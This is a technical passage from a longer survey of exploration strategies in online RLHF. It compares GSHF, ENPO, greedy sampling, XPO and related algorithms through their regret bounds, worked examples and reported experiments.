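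The proof requires only that the search include π*, so it would also work without the KL condition, in a search over all policies. Xiong and colleagues add the condition so that the exploring policy converges as well. This helps in a companion theorem for rounds of one prompt each, where the total shortfall of the greedy policy is of order (d/γ)·√T. The same bound holds for the average of the greedy and exploring policies, so a service that shows users both responses has some assurance about each.

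### Two policies that disagree as much as possible

Earlier algorithms gave the two sides equal roles. Saha's 2021 work on dueling bandits and the 2023 work of Saha, Pacchiano and Lee on reinforcement learning both take the set of options that could still be optimal and choose the two that disagree most. This works for a similar reason. If π* is in the set, no member can differ from π* by more than the chosen two differ from each other, so shrinking that largest disagreement reduces how far every member could fall short of π*.

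In the example with Σ = diag(100, 4, 1), this rule would pair a policy that always writes informally with one that never does, so every labeled pair would contain one informal and one formal response. GSHF always uses the greedy policy as one of the two policies, so only half of its pairs differ in informality.

The advantage of the symmetric rule is limited, however. By the triangle inequality, the largest disagreement between any two members of a set that contains π₁ is at most twice the largest disagreement with π₁. Fixing one side at the greedy policy therefore reduces the uncertainty that a round addresses by at most a factor of two. But the learner then gets one policy from ordinary training and has to search for only the other. The greedy policy is also the one it would deploy, so each round produces responses from a usable model.

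### What the average features leave out

GSHF maximizes a score that compares the mean features of two policies, while the judge compares individual responses. The score is therefore zero when π₂ is the same as π₁, even though two responses drawn from one policy usually differ and labeling them still provides information.

For a single prompt, the average of z zᵀ over pairs of independent draws is

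Cov(π₁) + Cov(π₂) + v vᵀ, with v = φ(π₁) − φ(π₂),

where Cov(π) is the covariance matrix of the features of responses from π. GSHF takes only v into account when it chooses π₂. When the greedy policy writes informally half the time, this can be quite misleading. Pairing it with the policy that always writes informally gives the highest score for informality, and half of the pairs differ in that feature. But half of the pairs also differ if the greedy policy supplies both responses. For this feature the search gains nothing.

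The search does help when the greedy policy has nearly settled on one style while its reward estimate is still uncertain. Suppose it writes informally only 1% of the time, with the same error bar on the weight. If both responses come from the greedy policy, they differ in informality in 2% of pairs. The condition lets an exploring policy write informally 25% of the time. Pairing one response from each policy then raises the share of pairs that differ to about 25%, so each label provides about 13 times as much information about the weight.

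The theorem still holds despite this omission because averaging the features can only lower the score, so the labels provide at least as much information as the proof assumes. But the rule can fail to select a policy whose responses vary usefully around the same mean, and it can select an exploring policy with greater drawbacks than another that would provide just as much information.

Wu and colleagues avoid averaging over the exploring policy by scoring its responses one at a time. For a linear reward, the bonus of a response in their algorithm is

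b(x, y) = min(1, c·‖φ(x, y) − φ(x, π₁)‖_{Σ⁻¹}),

and the exploring policy is π₁(y|x)·exp(b(x, y)/β), normalized. This is the formula for the optimal policy with the bonus as the reward and the greedy policy as the reference. If the greedy policy writes informally half the time, formal and informal responses are equally far from its mean and get equal bonuses for informality. The exploring policy then keeps the same mix, which, as the calculation above shows, loses nothing. If the greedy policy writes informally 1% of the time, the exploring policy does so about 10% of the time. Drifting rises to about one response in 200,000, which is the most that any plausible optimal policy would do.

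Their exploring policy's total shortfall grows logarithmically, compared with √T in the companion theorem for GSHF, because of the KL penalty. An error of size e in the estimated reward shifts the policy's log-odds by e/β, and the divergence from π* grows with the square of that shift, so the shortfall is of order e²/β. By the determinant argument above, the sum of squared errors over rounds grows only logarithmically. The analysis of GSHF sums the errors themselves, and that sum can grow like √T.

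Wu and colleagues designed the algorithm for private labels, where each label is reversed with a fixed probability before the learner receives it. Setting that probability to zero gives the ordinary case, and raising it to 38% makes the bound about 17 times larger. They describe the online algorithm as computationally intractable and test only an offline one, on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so this explorer has not yet been tested on a language model.

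### Dropping the condition on the exploring policy

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) removes the KL condition. Its algorithm, PbPO, pairs last round's policy with whichever available policy has the most uncertain mean features relative to it. After collecting the label, PbPO trains the next policy to maximize its smallest improvement over last round's policy across all reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one.

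With one label per round, Jia proves that the total shortfall is of order κd√T, where κ plays the part of 1/γ. The corresponding label count, κ²d²/ε², matches that of GSHF, as one would expect if the condition isn't needed for the main policy's guarantee. Jia also shows that no algorithm can do better than order d√T, so apart from κ and logarithmic factors there is nothing left to gain in the worst case. (PbPO's objective has no KL penalty, which is why the faster logarithmic rate isn't available.)

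The average case could be quite different. In the running example, PbPO's exploring policy would drift into another language in every response until the labels covered that direction as thoroughly as the others. GSHF's condition prevents most of this waste.

Jia runs PbPO on language models. The practical version keeps the matrix of feature differences, maximizes the same score to get the exploring policy, and then alternates between gradient steps on the policy and on the reward model. Jia reports higher accuracy than other preference optimization methods on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, including MMLU and GSM8K. PbPO changes both the exploring policy and the way the main policy learns, so comparing complete methods doesn't show how much the exploring policy contributed.

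### Preferences without a reward function

All of these algorithms assume that a hidden reward explains the labels. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, partly because groups of people can have cyclic preferences. They also trained two models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model: a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that reads both responses and predicts the winner directly. The direct model was right on 94.8% of the reasoning comparisons in a standard test, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. On the other three categories, they were within two points.

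Without a reward there may be no best response, so the aim becomes a policy that no opponent beats. Two policies play a game in which each tries to win the judge's preference and pays the usual KL penalty. The equilibrium policy scores at least one half against every opponent, where the score is the chance of winning adjusted for both penalties. The learner fits a preference function P̂ to the labels and takes the equilibrium policy of the estimated game as π₁. Its exploring policy is the opponent for which the ratio

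|P(π₁ beats π₂) − P̂(π₁ beats π₂)| / √(λ + squared disagreements between P and P̂ on past pairs)

can be largest, over all preference functions P in the model class.

Under the estimate, π₁ scores at least one half against every opponent. If its true score against some opponent is lower, the estimate for that match must be off by at least the shortfall below one half. The exploring policy is the opponent for which the estimate could be most wrong, so the uncertainty about π₁'s match against it bounds the shortfall against any opponent. Here too, the theorem doesn't require the exploring policy to perform well, although Ye and colleagues describe a variant that restricts the search to policies near π₁ so that both policies converge.

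Their label count grows with the square of the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions, and with 1/ε². It has no explicit factor of 1/γ, because they measure error in win probability. The exponential factor can still enter indirectly, because when the labels do follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, their bound on the ratio is the GSHF score multiplied by 1 + e^B.

### Why nobody can compute the exact rule for a neural network

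Even with linear rewards, finding the exploring policy is much harder than finding the greedy one. The norm in the GSHF score, ‖v‖_{Σ⁻¹}, is the largest value of w·v over all directions w with ‖w‖_Σ ≤ 1. For a fixed w, the search is ordinary RLHF with reward w·φ and reference π₁, and the best policy is proportional to π₁·exp(s·w·φ) for some number s. The difficulty is choosing w. There are only two choices when there is one feature, such as more or less informal, but a continuum when there are thousands. The best choice can also vary between prompts, and each candidate would require training another policy.

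Computing even one error bar for a neural reward model requires searching over all the networks that fit the labels, and the learner would have to repeat that search for every policy it considers. With an ensemble of five reward models, the learner would only have to check the differences between ten pairs of models, but it would miss any mistake that all five share.

Wu and colleagues' formula gives the exploring policy directly once the bonuses are known, so it avoids the search over policies. It still requires the bonus for every response the policy might generate, and each bonus involves a search over reward functions.

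To run such an algorithm on a language model, researchers therefore replace the exploring policy with something easier to compute. Ye and colleagues use the best of four samples from the current policy, reasoning that it stays close to π₁ while differing from it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-SFT, for three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The trained model beat GPT-4 Preview in 17.7% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 9.4% for the best offline method and 4.6% for the starting model. Both offline methods trained once on two sampled responses per prompt. No baseline drew both responses from the updated policy, so fresh data alone might account for the whole gain.

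### An adversarial explorer

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (the algorithm is ENPO) examines whether sampling from the updated policy would be enough in the game setting. It considers INPO, an existing method that draws all responses from the current policy and repeatedly moves the policy towards responses that beat the current version. The paper constructs a game in which INPO stays a constant distance from equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, as long as 4n(T + 1) ≤ δ·e^(1/(4β)), where n is the number of samples per round. For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this covers runs of up to about 1.8 billion samples. At β = 0.1, the result doesn't apply even to a run with one sample. The argument for deliberate exploration therefore depends heavily on β being small.

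To choose the explorer that it pairs with an earlier version of the policy, ENPO uses the policy's own probabilities, much as DPO does, and needs no reward or preference model. For an alternative policy π, let g(y) be the log-ratio of the current policy's probability of y to that of π. ENPO searches for the explorer and the alternative that together maximize

(mean g on recent responses − mean g on the explorer's responses)² / (λ + squared differences in g on past pairs).

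A large value means that the past pairs barely constrain the disagreement. The policy update adds a term that rewards high probability on the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each step small. The combination removes the exponential dependence on 1/β and gives a total shortfall of order √T. But ENPO needs a great many labels because it re-estimates the win rate of every stored response against the current policy in each round, which takes about a million comparisons in round 100 alone.

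BENPO, a second algorithm in the same paper, looks for uncertain responses to each prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues look for an uncertain policy. This finer search reduces the total shortfall to order log T, but BENPO needs a procedure that solves the estimated game exactly in every round.

DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search for the explorer with a surrogate adversary that it updates along with the policy. The experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and run three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs, for different step sizes of the policy update. The starting model scores 34.8%.

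| Step size, relative to default | β | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

With each method at its best setting, DENPO scores 4.6 points higher than INPO. With the default step size, DENPO is slightly behind. Its lead appears when the steps are large and β is small. This fits the theory, which predicts that exploration matters most at small β. A simpler explanation also fits, because DENPO includes the term that keeps the policy close to its own recent responses, and this would prevent large steps from damaging the model even if the surrogate adversary had no effect.

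## Pairing the greedy policy with the starting model

Searching for an exploring policy takes a lot of computation, and nobody can do it exactly for a neural network. The starting model needs no search because it already exists. It also stays the same throughout training, and its responses usually differ from the greedy policy's. If pairing a greedy response with one from the starting model gives the learner enough information, the second response doesn't need to explore.

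### GSHF Option I

Option I of GSHF pairs the greedy policy π̂ with the starting model π_ref in every round. Errors in the estimated reward then matter along two directions, from π_ref to π̂ and from π_ref to π*. The pairs collected during training cover the first direction. The algorithm does not deliberately collect data along the second, so Xiong and colleagues assume that comparisons gathered before training cover it.

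As with Option II, the guarantee holds with high probability for the greedy policy from at least one of about d rounds. Its shortfall is of order

√(d/(γ²m)) + c·‖φ(π*) − φ(π_ref)‖_{Σ⁻¹},

where Σ includes both the initial dataset and the online pairs. More prompts per round shrink the first term. The second is the error bar on the direction from π_ref to π*. It shrinks like 1/√(mT) if the initial dataset covers that direction well and is about as large as all the online rounds together. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic, since Meta's initial and online datasets for Llama 2 were of similar size.

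They also expect the online pairs to improve coverage, because as the greedy policy approaches π*, its pairs with the starting model come to cover exactly the direction that matters. This argument is somewhat circular, because the greedy policy approaches π* only if the labels already lead it there.

### The 2023 experiment

Xiong and colleagues tested Option I in 2023 on Open-LLaMA-3B, with β = 0.1 and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model both to judge responses and to compute the "gold" reward for the evaluation. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 labelled pairs collected in advance. Option I started with 25,000 pairs and collected 52,000 more labels over three rounds, so both methods used the same number of labels.

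| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Rejection sampling, one step | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Rejection sampling, several steps | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| GSHF Option I | 2.67 | 2.46 |

GPT-4 preferred Option I to offline DPO on 42 of 100 prompts and offline DPO on 13, with 45 ties.

The experiment compares online with offline data but doesn't compare different pairings. No method drew both responses from the latest policy, or paired the greedy policy with anything except the starting model. The rejection-sampling methods also got most of the gain without online labels, by training a reward model on the offline pairs and using it to label newly sampled responses. The multi-step version achieved 85% of Option I's improvement over offline DPO.

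Length may also have contributed. The average response length for Option I grew from 161 to 263 over the three rounds, compared with 241 for offline DPO, and Xiong and colleagues warn that many preference models favour longer answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they replaced the starting model as the partner with the best of eight samples from the current policy.

### What the starting model adds to every pair

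A pair adds Cov(π̂) + Cov(π_ref) + v vᵀ to Σ on average. The Cov(π_ref) term is useful because it is present in every round, whatever the greedy policy does, but the theorem for Option I leaves out this benefit. If early labels make informal responses look worse than they are, the greedy policy may stop writing them, while the starting model will continue to write them.

How much this helps depends on how much the starting model's responses vary. If it writes informally half the time, every pair adds at least 0.25 to the entry for informality in Σ, so 10,000 pairs add at least 2,500. If it writes informally once in 10,000 responses, its variation adds only about 1 over 10,000 pairs. The starting model is therefore a poor choice to pair with the greedy policy if the optimal policy relies heavily on something the starting model almost never writes.

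*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that the KL penalty limits how far this can go. The formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Z(x) is the average of that numerator over responses from the starting model, so it lies in the same range. So the probability the optimal policy gives any response is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the probability the starting model gives it. The same holds for every greedy policy if the estimated rewards also lie between 0 and 1.

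At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Almost every long text has a tiny probability, so the bound is more useful when applied to kinds of response, such as correct proofs. If the starting model finds a correct proof in one attempt in a million, the optimal policy finds one in at most about 2% of attempts. Better exploration cannot raise this limit, because it applies even to the policy that maximizes the training objective. A developer who wants more correct proofs has to lower β or start with a better model.

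Without the KL penalty, this limit would not exist, and the optimal policy would put all its probability on the best response, no matter how rarely the starting model generated it.

### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

In each round, the algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* takes one prompt, pairs the greedy policy with the starting model, and refits the reward after the label. It uses no bonus, confidence set or initial dataset. Its total shortfall provably grows only like log T.

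1. Because of the KL penalty, the greedy policy's shortfall is at most 1/β times the average *squared* error in the estimated reward. The average is over responses from a policy π_f that is optimal for some reward function between the estimate and the truth.
2. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes no policy, so the proof subtracts the average error on the starting model's responses. What remains is the squared error in the reward gap between a response from π_f and one from the starting model.
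3. The learner has never sampled from π_f. But π_f and the greedy policy each lie within a factor e^(1/β) of the starting model, so they are within e^(2/β) of each other. The average squared error on the learner's own pairs, multiplied by e^(2/β), is therefore a valid bound.
4. The sum of these squared errors over all rounds grows only logarithmically, by the same argument as for the exploring algorithms.

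The bounded ratio takes the place of Option II's search for an uncertain policy, at the price of an exponential factor.

The theorem states that the total shortfall is of order e^(1/β)·D·log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D is their eluder dimension. The proof gives a larger multiplier, 4e^(2/β + 1)/β. If the reward is linear, comparing π_f with the starting model's own responses, which appear in every pair, reduces this to order e^(1/β)/β. For general preferences, the earlier result of Ye and colleagues implied a √T bound. The paper proves a logarithmic bound for this case too, but the multiplier in its proof grows like e^(9/β).

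Earlier optimistic algorithms already achieved logarithmic regret under Bradley–Terry. Greedy sampling takes much less computation, but its regret bound has the extra exponential factor because it leaves out the optimism. The paper leaves open whether the factor is necessary.

### How long a good response can stay hidden

A small example suggests that part of it is. Suppose one kind of response has a true reward of 1 and all others have 0, but the current estimate is 0 for every response. The greedy policy then equals the starting model. If the starting model writes the good kind with probability p, about one in every 1/(2p) pairs contains it, since either response could be the good kind. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1.

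| p | Share under the optimal policy | Shortfall per round until it appears | Labels until it appears | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99.6% | 0.53 | 50 | 27 |
| 10⁻³ | 96% | 0.31 | 500 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 69% | 0.12 | 5,000 | 580 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 0.020 | 50,000 | 990 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2% | 0.0022 | 500,000 | 1,090 |

Rarer responses take longer to appear, but missing them costs less per round. The product levels off at about β·e^(1/β)/2, or 1,100, however small p becomes. This is the bounded-ratio argument at work. (In practice the learner needs several appearances, because at a reward gap of 1 the worse response still wins 27% of the time.)

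The example doesn't depend on a badly chosen initial estimate. If the learner began by overrating the good kind, the greedy policy would try it at once. But a single unlucky label could reverse the estimate, and the learner would then have to wait for the good kind to appear again by chance. So some exponential growth in 1/β seems unavoidable for this rule. ENPO's construction in the previous section suggests the same for a different algorithm that samples only from its current policy.

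An optimistic learner would do far better if its features distinguish the good kind of response from everything else. It would treat the unknown reward as 1 until the labels ruled that out, so it would write the good kind as often as the optimal policy does, which is 69% of the time at p = 10⁻⁴. The first useful label would then come in the first or second round instead of around the 5,000th. XPO, an optimistic version of DPO, also pairs the trained policy with the starting model, but relies on the trained policy to explore.

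However, the example is close to a worst case, because the learner can't infer anything about the rare response from the common ones. Often the reward increases gradually with features that already vary among the starting model's responses, such as accuracy or detail. The learner can then estimate their weights from ordinary pairs. Each new greedy policy writes better responses than the last, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the starting model to produce an excellent one by chance.

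Intermediate steps can greatly raise the acceptance rate of rejection sampling. Xiong and colleagues calculate that if the average response's reward is 1 below the best, using rejection sampling to get from the starting model to the optimal policy at β = 0.1 accepts only about 0.00004 (e⁻¹⁰) of the samples. Their multi-step method lowers β gradually, and with 11 steps it can accept more than a third of the samples at each step.

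### When the guarantee says nothing

In the example, the worst-case total regret is about 15 at β = 0.2, 1,100 at β = 0.1 and 12 million at β = 0.05. A total of 1,100 is tolerable in a run with 77,000 labels because it averages 0.014 per round.

At β = 0.05, the argument is not reassuring. A kind of response that the starting model writes once in 150,000 attempts could make up more than 99.9% of the optimal policy's responses. In a run with 77,000 labels, it would appear about once on average, and a learner that missed it would lose about 0.4 in reward. Exploration is most valuable here because the starting model can write the response and the optimal policy depends on it, but the label budget is too small to rely on it turning up by chance.

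The formal bound becomes uninformative much sooner than the example suggests. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in each round is at most 2, so a bound on the total over T rounds is informative only if it is below 2T. At β = 0.1, the multiplier in the proof is about 53 billion. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would be uninformative for any run of fewer than 26 billion labels.

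Greedy sampling's faster rate doesn't reduce the number of labels needed at realistic accuracies. For an average shortfall of ε, greedy sampling needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the theorem for GSHF. If the reward is linear with a weight vector of length 1, and we ignore every constant except the factor of 22,000 in the statement of the theorem, greedy sampling needs fewer labels only when ε is below about 0.001. With the multiplier from the proof, the threshold is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

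Rewards often cover a range wider than 1, which makes the ratio even larger. If they range from 0 to R, it becomes e^(R/β). In the experiment with Open-LLaMA-3B, the average gold reward rose by 2.4, so R was at least 2.4. At β = 0.1, the ratio is then at least e²⁴, or about 26 billion. The divergences above 25 in Anthropic's early runs imply a still larger ratio, because the divergence of a policy that is optimal for a reward with range R is at most R/β.

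Exploration is therefore unnecessary in two situations. The first is when R/β is only 1 or 2, so the optimal policy is never far from the starting model. The second is when R/β is large but the starting model already produces every important kind of response fairly often, at least once in a few thousand attempts when the budget is tens of thousands of labels. The theorem covers only the first situation. A developer can partly check for the second by sampling from the starting model, but this will not reveal a valuable kind of response that nobody has thought to look for.

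### Simulations with six responses

The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* are small. Each problem has six fixed responses, described by random vectors of five numbers, and each round has a random prompt of five numbers. The KL weight is β = 1, and every result is an average over five runs.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the paper compares greedy sampling with a policy that adds a bonus for uncertain responses, testing two bonus sizes. The starting model supplies the second response in each case. For general preferences, the exploring policy of Ye and colleagues was too hard to compute even at this scale, so the baseline takes its second response from a small tournament among samples from the greedy policy.

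All the methods had similar regret curves, and the greedy one ended slightly higher. This agrees with the theory but does little to test it. At β = 1, the worst case in the example above has a total regret below 1, so optimism could lower regret only slightly. Greedy sampling also converged with β at 1/2 and 1/3, but even at 1/3 the worst-case total would be only about 3. The interesting range, with β at 0.1 or below and some responses that the starting model rarely writes, remains untested. The paper calls for larger experiments.

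### Sampling the starting model first

The starting model can also be used to explore in a separate stage, without pairing its responses with the greedy policy's. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, analyze a two-stage algorithm that does this. It first draws both responses from the starting model and fits a reward to the labels. It then draws both responses from the resulting greedy policy, refits the reward to all the labels, and outputs the final policy.

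Their guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, D². To compute it, take two candidate reward functions and find the response on which they disagree most, after allowing for a constant shift per prompt. Divide the square of that disagreement by the variance of their disagreement over the starting model's responses. D² is the largest such ratio. With rewards up to B, the two stages need about

e^B·D²·log N/β² and e^B·log N/(βε)

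labels. The coverage coefficient appears only in the first stage, so the learner pays for poor coverage once, whatever accuracy it wants. In earlier analyses the cost of coverage multiplied the whole label count.

The first stage runs just long enough to reduce every reward error to about β. An error of that size shifts the log-odds of a response by only about 1, so the intermediate policy gives every response nearly the right probability. The proof therefore needs a factor of only e⁴, about 55, to relate the intermediate policy to the one that matters, compared with e^(2/β) for greedy sampling.

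This removes the exponential in 1/β, but D² can also be very large. If the starting model writes some kind of response with probability p, and only that kind's reward is uncertain, D² is of order 1/p. At p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the first stage would need tens of millions of labels. The first stage is longer than the second whenever D² exceeds β/ε, which is only 10 for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. With a linear reward in d features, D² can be of order d, but only if the starting model's responses cover the feature space well, which starting models are not designed to do.

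Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least about log N/(βε) labels when ε is small. This lower bound matches the second stage, but it is not exponential in 1/β, so it doesn't show that the exponential factor in the analysis of greedy sampling is inherent to the problem.

In a synthetic test with five responses, the two-stage method had a much smaller shortfall than a learner that used the same number of labels only on responses from the starting model. The starting model chose uniformly among the five responses, so it already covered them about as well as possible. The gain therefore came from adding pairs from the improved policy, and the test doesn't show how well the method works when the starting model rarely produces one of the responses.

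Measured by the contribution to Σ, mixing the two sources within each pair is never worse than keeping them apart, and it is better in the direction in which the two policies differ. Suppose half the labels go to pairs from the starting model and half to pairs from the greedy policy. For one prompt, the average contribution is then Cov(π_ref) + Cov(π̂). A mixed pair contributes the same amount plus v vᵀ.

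But Σ doesn't account for how lopsided a comparison is. As the policy improves, the greedy response beats the starting model's more often, and each label becomes less informative. At a reward gap of 2.4, the improvement in the Open-LLaMA-3B experiment, it would take 3.3 such labels to give as much information as one between equally good responses with the same feature difference. A fixed partner therefore becomes less useful during training, which is why Chen and colleagues upgrade theirs periodically. Keeping the sources apart also avoids most of these lopsided comparisons.

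### Counting only the top-ranked response

Greedy methods often work better than these bounds suggest. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, attributes part of the discrepancy to what the theory measures. The usual shortfall is zero only if the whole distribution over responses is right. Many applications instead use the learned reward to pick a single response, so the reward only has to rank the best one first.

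Kang therefore defines temperature-zero regret as the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response the learned reward ranks first. For example, suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, with a true reward gap of 0.3 and an estimated gap of 0.1. The estimate ranks them correctly, so the temperature-zero regret is zero. At β = 0.1, however, the greedy policy writes the better response 73% of the time and the optimal policy writes it 95% of the time, so the greedy policy's J is 0.027 lower.

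Under this criterion, the guarantees are much stronger. If all the pairs come from the starting model, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels. In the online version, total regret stays below a constant however long training lasts. Kang presents the online procedure as following *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, but draws both responses from the current policy, so the online bound doesn't cover pairs in which one response comes from the starting model.

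The proof relies on a margin, meaning that for every reward function the learner might fit, the best response must beat all others by at least some fixed amount. A learned reward then either picks the right response or makes a mistake of at least a certain size, and any reward function that makes such a mistake predicts the labels measurably worse. The chance that such a function still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of labels. These chances have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so the total regret stops growing. The online part of the argument again uses the bounded ratio between the current policy and the starting model.

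The margin is a strong assumption for language models. Changing one comma in the best response gives another response with almost the same reward, so the gap between the best and the second best is usually close to zero. The assumption is more plausible when the learned reward only has to choose among a few clearly different candidates, which is roughly how Kang defends it. Kang proves that the constants in the bounds exist but doesn't give their size, so the theorems can't be used to estimate how many labels a real run would need.

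The criterion is also of little help in choosing a partner. Pairs from the starting model alone already make the error exponentially small, so a better pairing rule could improve only the unknown constants.

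## Training the policy to be optimistic and choosing its partner

Searching for an exploring policy takes too much compute with a neural network, and pairing the greedy policy with the starting model finds rare good responses only by chance. A third approach adds a term to the DPO loss so that the trained policy overrates responses whose rewards are still uncertain given the labels so far. The trained policy then explores, and its partner only has to provide a useful comparison.

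### An optimistic reward estimate without error bars

An optimistic learner judges a reward function by how well it fits the labels and by how much reward it promises. Write ℓ(r) for the negative log-likelihood of the labels under a reward function r, and V(r) for the value of the best policy if r were true. The optimistic estimate minimizes

ℓ(r) − α·V(r).

Optimistic training selects the reward function with the highest achievable reward among those that fit the labels about equally well. The resulting policy earns a high reward if that estimate is accurate. Otherwise, it generates the overrated responses, and the judge's labels correct the estimate.

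The formula has a loophole, because adding 100 to every reward increases V(r) by 100 without changing the probability of any label. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) closes it by requiring the average reward of some fixed calibration policy to be zero. This policy could be the starting model.

V(r) seems to require a search over policies, but the reward formula behind DPO makes this unnecessary. For the policy π_r that is optimal for r, it gives

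r(x, y) − β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β·log Z(x)

for every response y. V(r) is the average of the right side over prompts. Since the right side doesn't depend on y, the learner can average the left side over any responses it likes, including the starting model's. Their average reward is zero, so

V(r) = −β·E_ref[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where E_ref averages over responses from the starting model. Putting the policy in place of the reward, as DPO does, turns the optimistic objective into the DPO loss plus one term. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, reach the same form by treating each token as a step in a decision process. Their algorithm, XPO, minimizes

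L(π) + α·Σ log π(y′|x),

where L(π) is the DPO loss, the sum runs over the starting model's responses in all the pairs collected so far, and α has absorbed the factor β. The term needs no additional samples and takes one line of code.

Since training minimizes the loss, a positive α shifts probability away from the starting model's responses and toward other responses. In a DPO-style model, a higher probability relative to the starting model means a higher implied reward, so the implied rewards of these other responses become too high. The DPO loss limits this overestimation because it rises whenever an implied reward gap contradicts the labels, so the overestimation is greatest where there are few labels.

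### What the term does in a small example

Xie and colleagues use an example to show what can happen without the term. It has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the starting model writes the better one with probability e^(−1/(8β)). At β = 0.01, that is about once in 270,000 attempts. The learner chooses between the starting model and the optimal policy, which almost always writes the better response.

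Ordinary online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. Until the better response is sampled, every pair contains two copies of the worse one, so both policies have the same DPO loss and the learner can keep the starting model. With probability at least 37%, the learner's shortfall stays at or above 1/8 for the first 134,000 rounds.

XPO breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. The log-probability of the worse response is almost 0 under the starting model and about −37.5 under the optimal policy, so each response from the starting model favours the optimal policy by 37.5α. XPO therefore selects the optimal policy after one label, and the next pair almost certainly contains both responses. If the untried response were instead worse by 0.5, each label on such a pair would count against the selected policy by about 0.09 on average, and the labels would correct the mistake as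 long as α was below about 0.0024.

The lower bound for online DPO requires β below 0.087, so it does not apply at β = 0.1, the value used in the XPO experiments. At β = 0.05, it covers only six rounds.

The example also hides a difficulty, because its learner can jump straight from one policy to the other, while a language model moves by small gradient steps. Suppose the starting model writes some kind of response with probability p, and the current policy writes it with probability q. The optimism term then pushes the implied reward of that kind of response up or down in proportion to (q − p)/β. At the start of training q equals p, so the average push is zero. If a few unlucky labels have reduced q below p, the term pushes q down further.

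This happens because the term rewards any departure from the starting model, including making a promising response less likely. The best overall solution is still optimistic, but gradient descent may not find it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the term makes the loss non-convex and expect the optimization to become harder as β shrinks. Their theorem assumes the learner solves the optimization problem exactly.

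### Why the starting model supplies the second response

Let r̂(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) be the reward implied by a policy π. Xie and colleagues prove that its shortfall J(π*) − J(π) is the sum of two averages:

- β·[log π(y′|x) − log π*(y′|x)], over responses y′ from the starting model;
- [r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)], over pairs with y from π and y′ from the starting model.

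The optimism term in the loss reduces the first average, which is negative if π gives the starting model's responses less log-probability than π* does. The second is the average error in the reward gap between a response from π and one from the starting model. XPO sends such pairs to the judge. If an optimistic policy has a large shortfall, there must therefore be reward-gap errors on these pairs, and the judge's labels will reveal them.

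Drawing both responses from the optimistic policy can prevent this correction. Suppose optimism has led the policy to write an untested kind of response 99.9% of the time. Only about 0.2% of its own pairs will compare that kind with another, so the judge will rarely test the policy's belief that it is good. If the partner is a starting model that hardly ever writes this kind of response, almost every pair will test that belief. Xie and colleagues say that sampling both responses from the current policy can fail at small β even when the starting model has good coverage.

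XPO's theorem covers any fixed partner, not only the starting model. After T rounds of one label each, the best policy found has a shortfall of order

(V_max + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·log(N·T/δ)·log²T / T).

Here R is the range of the rewards, V_max bounds the size of the policies' implied rewards, and N is the number of candidate policies. The coverability C is the smallest number for which some fixed distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. In the two-policy example, an even mixture gives each response at least half the probability that either policy gives it, so C is at most 2. If the starting model's distribution were used instead of the mixture, the factor would be about 270,000. The bound therefore avoids the explicit exponential in 1/β that affects greedy sampling.

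The number of labels still grows exponentially with the reward range R, like e^(4R), so raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about 3,000 before counting the other factors. Xie and colleagues describe this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and point out that all earlier guarantees had it.

VPO, the algorithm of Cen and colleagues, uses the same kind of term but draws both responses from the current policy. For a linear reward with d features and weights of length at most B, its total shortfall over T rounds is of order e^(2B + B/β)·√(κdT), where κ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy's probabilities to the starting model's. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. (Reversing the sign of the bonus makes VPO cautious instead of optimistic, which suits training on a fixed dataset.)

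SELM, another method from May 2024, trains with essentially the same bonus as XPO. According to Xie and colleagues, it has no guarantee on the number of labels it needs.

### A partner that improves during training

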